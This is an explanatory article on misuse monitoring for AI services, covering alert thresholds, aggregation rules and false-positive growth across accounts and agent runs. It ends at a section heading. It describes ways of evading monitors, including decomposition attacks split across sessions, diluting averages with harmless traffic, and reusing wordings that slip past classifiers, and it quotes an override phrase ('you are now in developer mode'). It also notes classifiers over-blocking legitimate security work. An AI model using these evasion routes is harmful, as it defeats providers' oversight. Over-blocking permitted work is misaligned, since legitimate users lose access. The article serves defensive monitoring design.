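# Setting alert thresholds for misuse scores on whole accounts and whole agent runs

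## From message scores to an alert about an account

Misuse monitoring means checking how people use an AI service for signs that they are using it to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, break into a computer network or work towards a weapon. The companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) automate most of this checking because their customers send far more messages than staff could read.

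A classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories, reads each message and gives it a *message score*, a number for how suspicious it looks. Other software then combines the scores of all the messages in a conversation, or of everything an account has sent over some period, into a single score. If that score passes a threshold, the software raises an *alert*, and a reviewer, either a person or another AI model, examines the account to find out whether anything is wrong. A low threshold sends reviewers many innocent accounts, while a high one means some guilty accounts are never reviewed.

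Microsoft publishes a fairly complete description of such a chain for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Classifiers assign a severity level to harmful text and images in what customers send and what the model returns. Algorithms then score each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, make a high score more likely. An AI model does the review by default, and an employee may step in when the automated review has too little confidence in its result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, outlines a similar sequence for accounts that reach set risk thresholds. It also states that the thresholds differ between products and will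 change over time.

### Why providers score whole histories

Providers block single messages, but they also have reason to look at whole accounts, because some kinds of harm take a long time to build up. In its system card for ChatGPT agent (2025), OpenAI describes how it worked out, with outside biosecurity experts, the steps by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It concluded that such a person would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* says that OpenAI worries less about one dangerous answer getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps. OpenAI labels this expectation a hypothesis. If it holds, a provider that looks at an account's history has many chances to notice what it missed in any one message.

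A real case from February 2026 followed the same pattern. OpenAI described a user who had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". Editing a status report is an ordinary request. But the reports, together with a plan against the Japanese prime minister that the model had refused to help with, revealed a covert influence campaign with at least hundreds of staff.

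Attackers can also split a task on purpose. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as a harmful goal split into sub-requests that together achieve it, though none does alone. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers targeted thirty victims with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using an outside program to give it small jobs that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic recognised the operation only later, by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

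In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same harmful tasks in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, and over separate sessions with no shared memory. On average, the attacks succeeded about twice as often over separate sessions as in a single prompt, although splitting the task made little difference for at least two of the models. A detector that judged each session alone was nearly always right when it flagged something, but it missed more than half of the attacks. The experiment covered only two kinds of harm, so the doubling is a rough guide at best. The finding that a per-session detector misses split attacks is more likely to generalize, because such a detector can't see the other sessions.

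Scoring messages may never catch another kind of harm, however a provider combines the scores. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Anthropic's Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing a page or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Every message in the click farm looks harmless and probably scores near zero, so no threshold on those scores can reliably separate the click farm from honest testing. To catch such harm, Anthropic had a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, alongside its ordinary classifiers.

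### Flags, units and two different thresholds

The *unit* of an alert is what the alert is about and what the reviewer opens. It may be an account, an organisation or a *trajectory*, which is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one conversation or one run of an agent (a model that acts by calling tools such as a web browser). Trajectories can be long. In one trace from Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and moves to mail the stolen data to the attacker only at message 67.

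A provider can score several units from the same traffic. Microsoft's abuse monitoring works on the customer's Azure resource, but Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, announced a separate feature that scores each person who uses the customer's product. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole organisation. Brown and colleagues instead group similar transcripts from many accounts and look for misuse in the group, because an attacker can open new accounts at will.

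The choice of unit determines the *exposure*, which is the number of scored messages or steps in which the unit could have been flagged. An organisation with ten thousand employees has a far larger exposure than any one employee, even if nobody there has ever sent a harmful message.

This chain has two thresholds, which are easy to confuse. The *message threshold* applies to a single message or agent step, and a message whose score passes it is a *flag*. An *aggregation rule* then combines many message scores into one score for the unit, and the *alert threshold* applies to that combined score. Qiyang describes a feature that computes an abuse score for each user as a weighted combination of the classifiers' results over all categories of harm. It then either applies a threshold to that score or selects the N users with the highest scores. Raising the message threshold produces fewer flags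 across all units. Raising the alert threshold leaves the flags unchanged, but an account then needs more of them, or more serious ones, to trigger an alert.

In the simplest case the difference disappears. Under the *any-flag rule*, the software raises an alert as soon as one message is a flag, so a single number does both jobs. The formal version in Pramod and colleagues is of this kind. Write $\sigma_t$ for the score of message $t$ and $\theta$ for the threshold. The first flag in a trajectory comes at

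$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t : \sigma_t \ge \theta\},$$

where $t$ runs over the messages that the monitor scores, and $t^*(\theta)$ is infinite if no score ever reaches $\theta$. A benign trajectory counts as a false positive whenever $t^*(\theta)$ is finite, whether it contains one flag or thirty. The benchmark then compares monitors by how much misuse they catch while fewer than 10% of benign trajectories contain a flag. That limit applies to trajectories, so it already takes their length into account. A limit on the share of benign *messages* would be a much weaker promise.

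### An invented service

Providers say little in public about their own numbers, so it helps to have a made-up case in which every quantity is known. As an illustration, take an invented service and follow it for one month. It has a million benign accounts:

- 900,000 light accounts, which send 20 messages each
- 90,000 regular accounts, which send 300 each
- 10,000 heavy accounts, which send 5,000 each

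Together they send 95 million messages, all harmless. Another 100 accounts misuse the service, and each sends 50 messages, all harmful. The classifier flags 1 in 10,000 of the harmless messages and half of the harmful ones.

The heavy accounts make up 1% of the total and send slightly more than half of the messages. This exact split is a guess, but real use is certainly lopsided. In the courses studied in *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024), 18 of the 214 students who used the chatbot sent over half of the messages. The invented service is more skewed, which seems reasonable because some of its customers run agents all day.

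The classifier raises few false alarms by published standards. It wrongly flags about one in 500 conversations of 20 harmless messages. The standard monitor that Brown and colleagues tested wrongly flagged one harmless session in 20, though it caught essentially all attacks that stayed within a single context. The classifier is less impressive on harmful messages, of which it catches half. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its biology monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set. But a patient misuser of the kind described above is trying to look harmless, so assuming that the classifier catches even half of their harmful messages is arguably optimistic.

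The results for the invented service also depend heavily on the assumption that flags fall independently of one another. Real flags cluster by account. A security researcher whose ordinary work resembles an attack will collect false flags week after week, so the same number of false flags falls on fewer benign accounts. A misuser who has found a wording that gets past the classifier will keep using it, so some misusers escape detection altogether.

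### Counting accounts instead of messages

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 95 million benign messages produce about 9,500 false flags in the month. Some heavy accounts collect several, so these flags land on about 8,400 different accounts. Each misusing account has 50 chances at one half, which makes it practically certain to receive at least one flag. If the invented service uses the any-flag rule, its month looks like this:

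| Invented service, one month | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misusing accounts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Benign accounts | 8,400 | 991,600 | 1,000,000 |
| All accounts | 8,500 | 991,600 | 1,000,100 |

The usual measures of a detector are ratios of these counts. *Recall* is the share of misusing units that receive an alert (100 out of 100, or 100%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign units that receive one (8,400 out of a million, or 0.84%). *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern real misuse (100 out of 8,500, or about 1.2%). The *base rate* is the share of all units that misuse the service in the stated period (100 out of 1,000,100, or roughly 1 in 10,000).

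Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so neither would change if the service had twice as many misusers. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how common misuse is. Someone who tested the same detector on 100 misusing accounts and 100 benign ones drawn from the invented service would expect about one false alert and a precision of about 99%. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety filter, notes that when harm is rare, precision on its own balanced test sets is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will face. For the same reason, Pramod and colleagues leave out the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

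The rarity of misuse is only part of the problem in the invented service. When results are counted by message, the classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.01% and about 21% of its flags are correct (2,500 out of 12,000), which is workable for a moderator who reads the flags one by one. When the same flags are counted by account, the false-positive rate is 84 times higher and precision falls to 1.2%. This happens because the correct flags are concentrated on 100 accounts, about 25 on each, while the false ones are spread over thousands. A list that shows each account once therefore merges most of the correct flags but keeps most of the false ones as separate entries.

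A provider could therefore test this classifier carefully, find that it passes 99.99% of harmless messages, and still give its reviewers a list on which 84 of every 85 names belong to innocent people. Heavy users are more likely to be listed wrongly, because each message they send is another chance of a false flag. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on catching users who try to copy a model by querying it, notes that a false-trigger rate per query may understate the risk for heavy benign users, so it also measures false triggers over simulated sessions of 50 queries. In the invented service, a heavy account sends 5,000 messages a month.

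## How false positives grow with history and volume

Under the any-flag rule, a short calculation gives a benign account's chance of a false alert. Suppose the classifier flags a harmless message with probability $p$, and a flag on one message makes a flag on the next neither more nor less likely. A single message then gets through unflagged with probability $1-p$, two in a row with probability $(1-p)^2$, and a whole history of $n$ messages with probability $(1-p)^n$. The account avoids an alert only if every message gets through, so its chance of a false alert is

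$$F(n) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

While $np$ (the expected number of false flags on the account) is well below one, $F(n)$ is very nearly $np$, so an account that sends twice as many messages has about twice the risk of a false alert. $F(n)$ later grows more slowly because more of the new flags land on accounts that already have one. At the invented service's rate of 1 in 10,000, a benign account reaches an even chance of a false alert after about 6,900 messages. The risk rises much faster with a less accurate monitor. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per step would raise a false alert on 40% of harmless ten-step runs.

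For the invented service, the formula gives these figures for one month:

| Benign accounts in the invented service | Messages each | Chance of a false alert | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 900,000 light | 20 | 0.2% | 1,798 |
| 90,000 regular | 300 | 3.0% | 2,660 |
| 10,000 heavy | 5,000 | 39% | 3,935 |

Heavy users make up 1% of the accounts but account for 47% of the false positives. Using the average message count misses this concentration. The mean benign account sends 95 messages, and putting $n = 95$ into the formula gives about 9,500 false positives, close to the true total of 8,400. But it also gives every account a false-positive risk of just under 1%, when the real risks range from 0.2% to 39%.

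How a service grows also matters. If the invented service doubled its number of accounts, false positives would double but nobody's risk would change. If existing customers instead sent twice as many messages, perhaps because they started running agents, false positives would rise to about 15,200 and a heavy user's risk would rise from 39% to 63%.

An organisation's larger exposure to false flags can affect everyone in it. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for OpenAI's business customers, OpenAI may suspend access to its most cyber-capable models once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the customer has not attached identifiers to its end users, the suspension can apply to the whole organisation. In the invented service, a company with 250 light users sends 5,000 harmless messages a month, so there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is falsely flagged. The resulting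 alert usually concerns one employee if the company uses identifiers, but all 250 if it does not.

### What remains without independence

If flags are not independent, only a pair of limits remains, which Gao also states:

$$p \;\le\; F(n) \;\le\; \min(1,\, np).$$

The lower limit holds because an account is at least as likely to get a flag somewhere in its history as on its first message. The upper limit holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The rate equals the lower limit if the classifier flags either all or none of each account's messages, and it equals $np$ if no account gets more than one flag.

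For the invented service, these limits are 100 and 9,500 accounts. The figure of about 8,400, which assumes independent flags, is close to the upper limit. So if real flags tend to fall on the same accounts, the formula overstates the any-flag rule's false positives, and a provider that uses it for planning errs on the side of caution.

A provider can also measure the false-positive rate on whole histories directly instead of calculating it with the formula. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a monitor's false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe output sets off an alarm at any step. Measuring this risk accounts for any dependence between scores, but the result holds only for histories about as long as the measured ones. Estimating the rate for histories ten times as long still requires the formula, with its limits.

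### Lifetime totals, windows and decay

False alerts accumulate over months in the same way as over messages. If 0.1% of benign accounts get a false alert each month, and the months are independent, then the share with at least one after 36 months is $1-0.999^{36}$, or about 3.5%. Among a million benign accounts, that is roughly 35,000, compared with 1,000 in a single month. If instead the same accounts got the alerts every month, the share would stay at 0.1%, and those 1,000 accounts would get 36 false alerts each. Reviewers would see 36,000 false alerts in either case.

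False alerts accumulate faster in the invented service. After a year under the any-flag rule, about 58,500 of its million benign accounts have had a false alert, including all but about 25 of the heavy accounts.

Providers can slow this growth by letting old flags expire. In the invented service, a heavy account picks up one false flag every two months on average. Under a rule that waits for three flags, if flags never expire, 1.4% of heavy accounts reach the threshold within the first month and 94% within a year. Every benign account that stays active long enough will pass any fixed threshold on a lifetime total, so the rule measures an account's age and activity as much as how suspicious its behavior is.

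If the count restarts every month, the chance of a false alert stays at 1.4% in each month and comes to 16% over the year. That is a large improvement, but the chance still compounds, only more slowly. A monthly count also misses a misuser who collects one flag a month, while a lifetime total would produce an alert in the third month. Calendar months can also split a cluster of flags, so two on the last day of January and one on the first of February never add up to three. A window that slides forward each day avoids this last problem.

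Decay fades old flags out instead of deleting them on a set date. If $x_t$ is the number of new flags in month $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, the score is

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + x_t.$$

With $\gamma = 1/2$, a flag loses half its weight every month. An account that gets two flags a month has a score of 2 in the first month and 3 in the second, which is enough for an alert, even though no calendar month contains three flags. An account that gets one flag a month goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never reaches 2. So decay catches some of the slow misuse that a monthly window misses, but not the slowest. It also produces more false positives. Once the service has been running for a while, about 2.6% of benign heavy accounts have a score of 3 or more at the end of any given month, compared with 1.4% under the monthly count.

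Fixed windows are common in computer security. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring company networks, ships a default rule that raises an alert when the risk score of a user or machine passes 100 within 24 hours. Another default rule covers seven days and responds to the attack tactics that appear in that period. Running both a short and a long window is a sensible way to catch bursts and slower activity, but each additional rule gives a benign account another way to trigger an alert.

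AI providers have reasons to look further back. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since June 2026, sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models. With some exceptions, this applies even to business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. One reason Anthropic gives is to detect attacks that send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, though these would show up in almost any window. Another is to detect state-sponsored espionage, which becomes visible only across many requests. Thirty days is probably too short for some of the misuse that providers worry about, since OpenAI expects a person trying to make a virus to need weeks or months of help.

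Providers may keep flagged material much longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, the company may keep flagged chats for up to two years and their classification scores for up to seven. These periods limit how far back a score could reach, though the score may cover a shorter period. A provider that keeps the flags but discards the rest of the history no longer knows how many messages the flags came from. In seven years, a heavy account in the invented service would send 420,000 harmless messages and collect about 42 false flags. A reviewer who saw 42 flags and no message count could easily mistake the account for a serious case.

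### When false flags fall on the same people

Some people's honest work looks like misuse every day. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page about the safeguards on its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model, warns that automated detection may mistake security professionals' work for an attack and send their requests to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately blocks some work on its Opus and Sonnet models, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, that it acknowledges has legitimate defensive uses. Whether such a block counts as a false positive depends on whether the classifier is meant to detect misuse or risky topics. A penetration tester, whom clients hire to try to break into their systems, therefore has a much higher false positive rate per message than a novelist does. The same presumably goes for a toxicologist whose messages pass through a classifier for chemical weapons.

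Flags also cluster within a conversation. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported complaints from security researchers that Claude Code rejected even simple follow-up messages when something earlier in the conversation looked like a violation, and that they had to start a new session. A few complaints can't establish how often this happens, but it could plausibly happen with any classifier that reads the earlier conversation along with the newest message. One mistake could then be enough to trigger a rule that requires three flags.

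Statisticians call the result *overdispersion*, meaning that the number of flags varies more from account to account than it would if every message carried the same independent risk. Suppose 1,000 of the regular accounts in the invented service belong to people like the penetration tester, and the classifier flags 1% of their messages instead of 0.01%. Each account sends 300 messages and gets three false flags on average. Each has a 58% chance of getting three or more, so a three-flag rule produces about 578 false positives among these accounts. The independent model predicts fewer than one among all 90,000 regular accounts.

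These 1,000 accounts needn't make the classifier look any worse when the provider tests it on messages. If everyone else's rate drops to about 1 in 14,600, the month still has 9,500 false flags and the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. Only the distribution has changed:

| False positives in the invented service, one month | Independent flags | Flags clustered on 1,000 accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
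| Alert on any flag | 8,400 | 6,900 |
| Alert on three or more flags | 144 | 630 |

Clustering lowers the number of false positives under the any-flag rule, because repeat flags on the same account don't add to the count. Under the three-flag rule, it raises the number to more than four times what the independent model predicts, and over 90% of those false positives fall on the 1,000 accounts. A provider that chose the three-flag rule because the independent model predicted almost no errors would get many more than it expected.

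A real population doesn't divide neatly into two groups, and the *beta-binomial model* allows for a continuous range. Each account first draws its own message rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and the classifier then flags its messages independently at that rate. If the beta distribution has parameters $a$ and $b$, the average rate is $\mu = a/(a+b)$. The correlation between flags on two messages from the same account is $\rho = 1/(a+b+1)$. For an account with $n$ messages, the variance of the number of flags $X$ is

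$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = n\mu(1-\mu)\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $\rho = 0$ the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the independent model. Because $\rho$ is multiplied by $n-1$, a correlation that looks negligible can greatly increase the variance over a long history. For the 90,000 regular accounts of the invented service, with the average rate still at 1 in 10,000, setting $\rho$ to 0.01 makes the variance about four times as large as under the independent model. The number of accounts with at least one false flag falls from 2,660 to about 1,240, while the number with three or more rises from below one to about 320.

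A provider can check for this before fitting any model by counting the benign accounts with two or more flags. The invented service's regular accounts would include about 40 of these if flags were independent, and about 570 if $\rho = 0.01$. The beta-binomial ignores the order of the flags, so it treats a run of flags in one bad conversation the same as flags spread steadily over time. Its smooth curve may also fit a small, distinct group of accounts badly, even though that group supplies most of the alerts.

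Time windows do little for people whose false-flag rate is permanently high. Each of the 1,000 accounts in the example has a 58% chance of a false alert under the three-flag rule every month, or about seven false alerts a year. OpenAI seems to have had something like this in mind when it wrote in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, because some users would not want to join its verification programme. A researcher who was falsely flagged would then lose one request instead of continued access to the model. But a check on one request can't combine evidence from many. OpenAI's newer rules for API customers still allow it to limit a user or a whole organisation once activity passes a threshold.

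### Measured false positives in longer histories

Few measurements exist of how false positives grow with history, and those few need careful reading. The detector in *Let Them Steal* raises a query's score with the number of queries already sent in the session. Every query starts at 0.20. It gains 0.15 if it is at least eight tokens (word pieces) long, up to 0.15 for words such as "define" or "explain", and an amount that grows by 0.0014 with each query until it reaches 0.35. In 500 simulated benign sessions of 50 queries each, the paper reports false-trigger rates of 4.2% at a threshold of 0.4, 1.3% at 0.5 and zero at 0.6.

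The zero follows from the scoring formula, which gives a score of at most 0.57 after 50 queries. No session of that length could have passed 0.6, whatever the user typed. By the same formula, a long query with a suspicious keyword passes 0.6 from about query 72, and any query of eight tokens passes it from about query 180. The paper also reports no false triggers among some simulated heavier users, but the heaviest sent only 100 queries in a session. Because the counter restarts with each session, the detector never processes a very long history. The paper proposes scoring whole accounts as future work that would need careful calibration. If the counter did not restart between sessions, a heavy account in the invented service would reach query 180 on its second day.

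The 4.2% is also doubtful as a rate per session. The paper explains it as a 14% chance of a trigger on each of the last 15 queries, averaged over all 50, which makes it a rate per query. On that explanation, the chance of at least one trigger in a session is at least 14%, and it would be about 90% if the 15 chances were independent. The exact session rate depends on how the triggers cluster.

Some evidence from banking suggests that false positives don't always grow with history. Lim, Tae and colleagues (2026), in *TRACK*, trained models to spot money laundering from the individual transactions of an account. They then showed the models more and more of the transactions in harmless accounts, from 1 up to 128, without changing the threshold. False positives stayed low in the models that pick out the most suspicious features instead of averaging, whereas they should have climbed steadily if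 each transaction were another independent chance of a mistake.

This is a counterexample to the simple formula, and there are plausible reasons for it. The models learned from whole accounts, and the threshold also came from whole accounts, so the training had probably already allowed for size. In one of the models, an extra transaction can lower an account's score, which can't happen under the any-flag rule. But the test is weaker evidence about long histories than it appears. In the two datasets of real transactions, the median account had only two transactions in the period studied, so at least half the accounts had no more than two. The datasets with long histories, with medians of 189 and 216 transactions, came from simulators.

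A study from Meta provides evidence that false positives share a cause. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how to recognise business advertising accounts that an attacker has taken over. On 397 difficult cases, an AI agent working alone made 138 false positives. In 109 of them, the business had changed its advertising content, its language or the countries it advertised in. A fuller system, which left the final decision to learned rules and a statistical model, made 41 false positives, 32 of which involved the same kind of change. The fuller system made far fewer mistakes, but almost the same proportion of them, just under 80%, involved businesses that had done something new.

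The exact proportion should be treated with some caution because the cases were hard ones from a single platform, and the paper gives the number of compromised accounts as 60 in its text, while its results imply 50. In addition, a fixed rule based on the agent's own signals classified an error as "benign shift" whenever the agent had detected a change and neither of two earlier categories applied, whether or not the change had misled the agent. The breakdown also covers only errors, so it does not show how many correctly cleared businesses had changed in the same ways.

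A legitimate change in how an account is used could plausibly cause repeated false flags. A company that starts advertising in Brazil will probably continue, and a monitor that compares its activity with its old habits may flag it again at the next check. An older account has also had more time to change, so its risk of a false alert may grow with age even if it sends very few messages.

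## How the aggregation rule changes the false-positive rate

The any-flag rule makes a false alert more likely as an account grows because another harmless message can raise the account's score but never lower it. Other rules respond differently to extra harmless messages, so they produce different numbers of false positives, often on different accounts. In the table, $n$ is the number of scored messages and $\sigma_{(1)} \ge \sigma_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are their scores sorted from highest to lowest. $C_j$ is the set of worrying capabilities that session $j$ displayed, such as working code for a fake login page.

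| Rule | Score of the unit | Effect of one more harmless message |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t \sigma_t$ | Stays the same or rises |
| Count of flags | Number of $t$ with $\sigma_t \ge \theta$ | Stays the same or rises by one |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \sigma_t$ | Moves towards that message's score |
| Sum | $\sum_t \sigma_t$ | Rises by that message's score |
| Sum of the $k$ highest | $\sigma_{(1)} + \dots + \sigma_{(k)}$ | Stays the same or rises, up to a ceiling |
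| Union of capabilities | Size of $C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots$ | Stays the same or rises, up to a ceiling |

### The maximum and the count of flags

Thresholding the maximum score is equivalent to the any-flag rule, so a benign account's risk of a false flag is again $1-(1-p)^n$. The exposure $n$ depends partly on how the provider builds the monitor. Some monitors in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues score every message in a trajectory, while others score only the agent's own messages, which gives a benign trajectory fewer chances of a false flag.

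A count rule waits for $k$ flags. If flags are independent, the number of false flags $X$ on a benign account has a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(X \ge k) = 1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \approx \frac{(np)^k}{k!},$$

where the approximation holds while $np$ is well below one. For the invented service, the exact formula gives these figures for one month:

| Flags needed in the invented service | False positives | Of these, heavy accounts |
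|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8,393 | 3,935 |
| 2 | 943 | 902 |
| 3 | 144 | 144 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |

Waiting for three flags before alerting removes 98% of the false positives and raises the share of alerts that concern real misuse from 1.2% to about 41%. Recall barely falls, because a misusing account gets about 25 flags on average. These figures assume that flags occur independently. In the earlier example with clustered flags, the same rule produced 630 false positives.

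Nearly all of the remaining false positives are heavy accounts. A heavy account is 13 times as likely as a regular one to get a false alert under the any-flag rule, but about 3,300 times as likely under the three-flag rule, where the probability of a false alert is roughly proportional to the cube of $np$. For the same reason, the three-flag rule is more sensitive to growth in use. If every benign customer of the invented service sent twice as many messages, false positives would rise more than fivefold under the three-flag rule, from 144 to about 806, but would not quite double under the any-flag rule.

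A provider could also reach 144 false positives by keeping the maximum and raising the message threshold until the classifier flags only 1 in 660,000 harmless messages. About 76 of the false positives would then be heavy accounts, 41 regular and 27 light, roughly in proportion to the messages each group sends. This is arguably fairer to heavy users, but it may lower recall. If only 5% of harmful messages scored above the new threshold, about 92 of the 100 misusing accounts would send at least one that was flagged.

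The count rule often misses brief misuse. Someone who needs only four harmful messages, each with an even chance of a flag, gets at least one flag 94% of the time but three or more only 31% of the time. Someone who needs only one message never triggers a three-flag rule. The maximum catches both cases more often, but it misses decomposition attacks in which no single message looks bad.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested a maximum on 240 sessions, all eight user turns long, in which each harmful session had harmless counterparts on similar topics. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions, the maximum flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. Most of this problem probably came from the score, which measured how far the conversation had drifted from its opening topic, rather than from the maximum. On two of the three kinds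 of attack, the maximum ranked harmful sessions above harmless ones almost perfectly, but on the third it ranked every harmless session above every harmful one. Catching 90% overall required a threshold low enough to flag attacks of the third kind, and that threshold also flagged most of the harmless sessions. Averaging over a sliding window instead didn't help, because the score still ranked harmless sessions above harmful ones for the third kind.

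### Averages and dilution

An account's mean score settles towards its typical score as the account grows, so a benign account whose typical score is below the threshold becomes less likely to trigger a false alert. The risk is greater for small accounts, where one odd message can change the mean a lot.

Suppose the invented service alerts when at least 5% of an account's messages are flagged, which is the same as setting a threshold of 0.05 on the mean of scores that are either 0 or 1. A light account sends 20 messages, so one false flag is enough to trigger an alert. A regular account would need 15 false flags and a heavy one 250, which practically never happens. The service therefore has about 1,800 false positives in the month, all from light accounts.

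Under this rule, a misuser can hide in ordinary traffic. The invented service's misusers send 50 harmful messages and nothing else, so about half their messages are flagged and the rule catches them easily. If one of them also sent 5,000 harmless messages, the flagged share would fall to about 0.5% and the account would look normal. An attacker can easily do this with a script. It can also happen unintentionally, when someone misuses an account that a whole team uses for its daily work.

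Google DeepMind measured how strongly length affects the maximum and the mean, though for the tokens of a single prompt instead of the messages of an account. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. A probe can score every token, and an aggregation rule then combines the scores into one verdict on the prompt. They trained most of their probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for both training and choosing thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with public code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

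| Rule for combining token scores | Harmless coding prompts flagged, short | Harmless coding prompts flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The mean almost never flagged a long harmless prompt, but it missed nearly every long attack. The rule in the second row, which adds up the maximum score from each of 20 learned scorers, missed no long attacks but flagged four out of five harmless prompts. The formulas predict both failures, and both are close to their worst here.

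The second row is the most extreme of five variants that use a maximum over single tokens. The other four flagged between 1.85% and 44% of the long harmless prompts, so using a maximum does not always produce a false-positive rate this high. The probes also differ in more than their aggregation rule, so comparing short and long prompts within a row gives better evidence of the rule's effect than comparing rows.

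The third row is a compromise that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced for probes. It averages the scores within a short sliding window, ten tokens long in the Gemini version, and takes the highest of those averages. One stray token can't raise its window's average by much, but a harmful passage fills several windows no matter how much code surrounds it. An account-level version could average over ten consecutive messages. It would catch a burst of harmful messages but miss an attacker who sends one a day among a hundred harmless ones.

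Dilution also affects other kinds of detector. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested ways of spotting false statements in a model's answers. It compared them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On one model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. On a smaller model the lead was only about one point at either length, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how concentrated the evidence is.

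### Peak + Accumulation

Giving recent messages more weight does not solve the problem with averages. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, considers a weighted average in which the last message of a conversation counts twice as much as the first. If every message has the same score $s$, then whatever the weights $w_i$ are,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s}{\sum_i w_i} = s\,\frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = s.$$

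Under a weighted average, twenty equally suspicious messages in a row score the same as one on its own. No weighted average can exceed the highest single score, so if every message falls just short of the threshold, the conversation does too. Corll goes a little too far in equating a wholly suspicious conversation with one suspicious turn among clean ones, because the clean turns would pull the second average down. An average does respond to the share of suspicious messages, but not to how long they go on.

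Corll's alternative is for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the language model and has to decide within microseconds whether to block a request. It searches each message for phrases in categories such as role confusion ("you are now in developer mode") and adds up the weights of the categories it finds to get a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The score of the conversation is

$$S = \max_i s_i + 0.45\,r + 0.15\,(d-1) + \beta,$$

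capped at 1, where $r$ is the share of messages with any match and $d$ is the number of different categories matched (the third term is zero if there are none). The bonus $\beta$ adds 0.2 if scores rise over at least three consecutive turns and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The proxy blocks the request when $S$ reaches 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 for role confusion come to $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$ and lead to a block, while their weighted average would stay at 0.5.

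On 10,654 conversations that Corll had not used for tuning, the rule caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly blocked 121 of 10,066 benign conversations (1.20%). The false-positive rate is more informative than the recall, because nearly all of the benign conversations came from real ChatGPT users, while Corll assembled almost all of the attacks from suspicious sentences in the detector's own categories. Many of these attacks contain a match in every message. In the tuning data, recall jumped from 77% to 90% when the weight on $r$ went from 0.375 to 0.4, because a group of attacks scored exactly 0.3 in every message and crossed 0.7 together. Real attacks are unlikely to be so uniform. The rule also caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, where the attacks use innocent wording throughout.

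The formula's share term $r$ is an average, so it shrinks in a long conversation with few matches, while the peak and the number of categories never fall. Matches in any three of the proxy's four phrase-detected categories are enough to trigger a block, however many clean messages separate them, because the peak is then at least 0.4 and the extra categories add 0.3. If a provider applied the formula to an account's whole history, $r$ would become negligible for most benign users, and the rule would come close to taking the union of all categories the account had ever matched. A user who writes role-play one week and discusses AI safety rules the next could eventually be permanently blocked.

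Very short conversations are also at risk of false positives. A two-message conversation with one role-confusion match scores $0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725$ and is blocked, while a three-message conversation with the same match scores 0.65 and passes. By default the rule applies from two user messages, but the benign conversations from real users all had at least three, so the 1.20% false-positive rate doesn't cover conversations short enough for a single match to block them.

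### Sums and the highest scores

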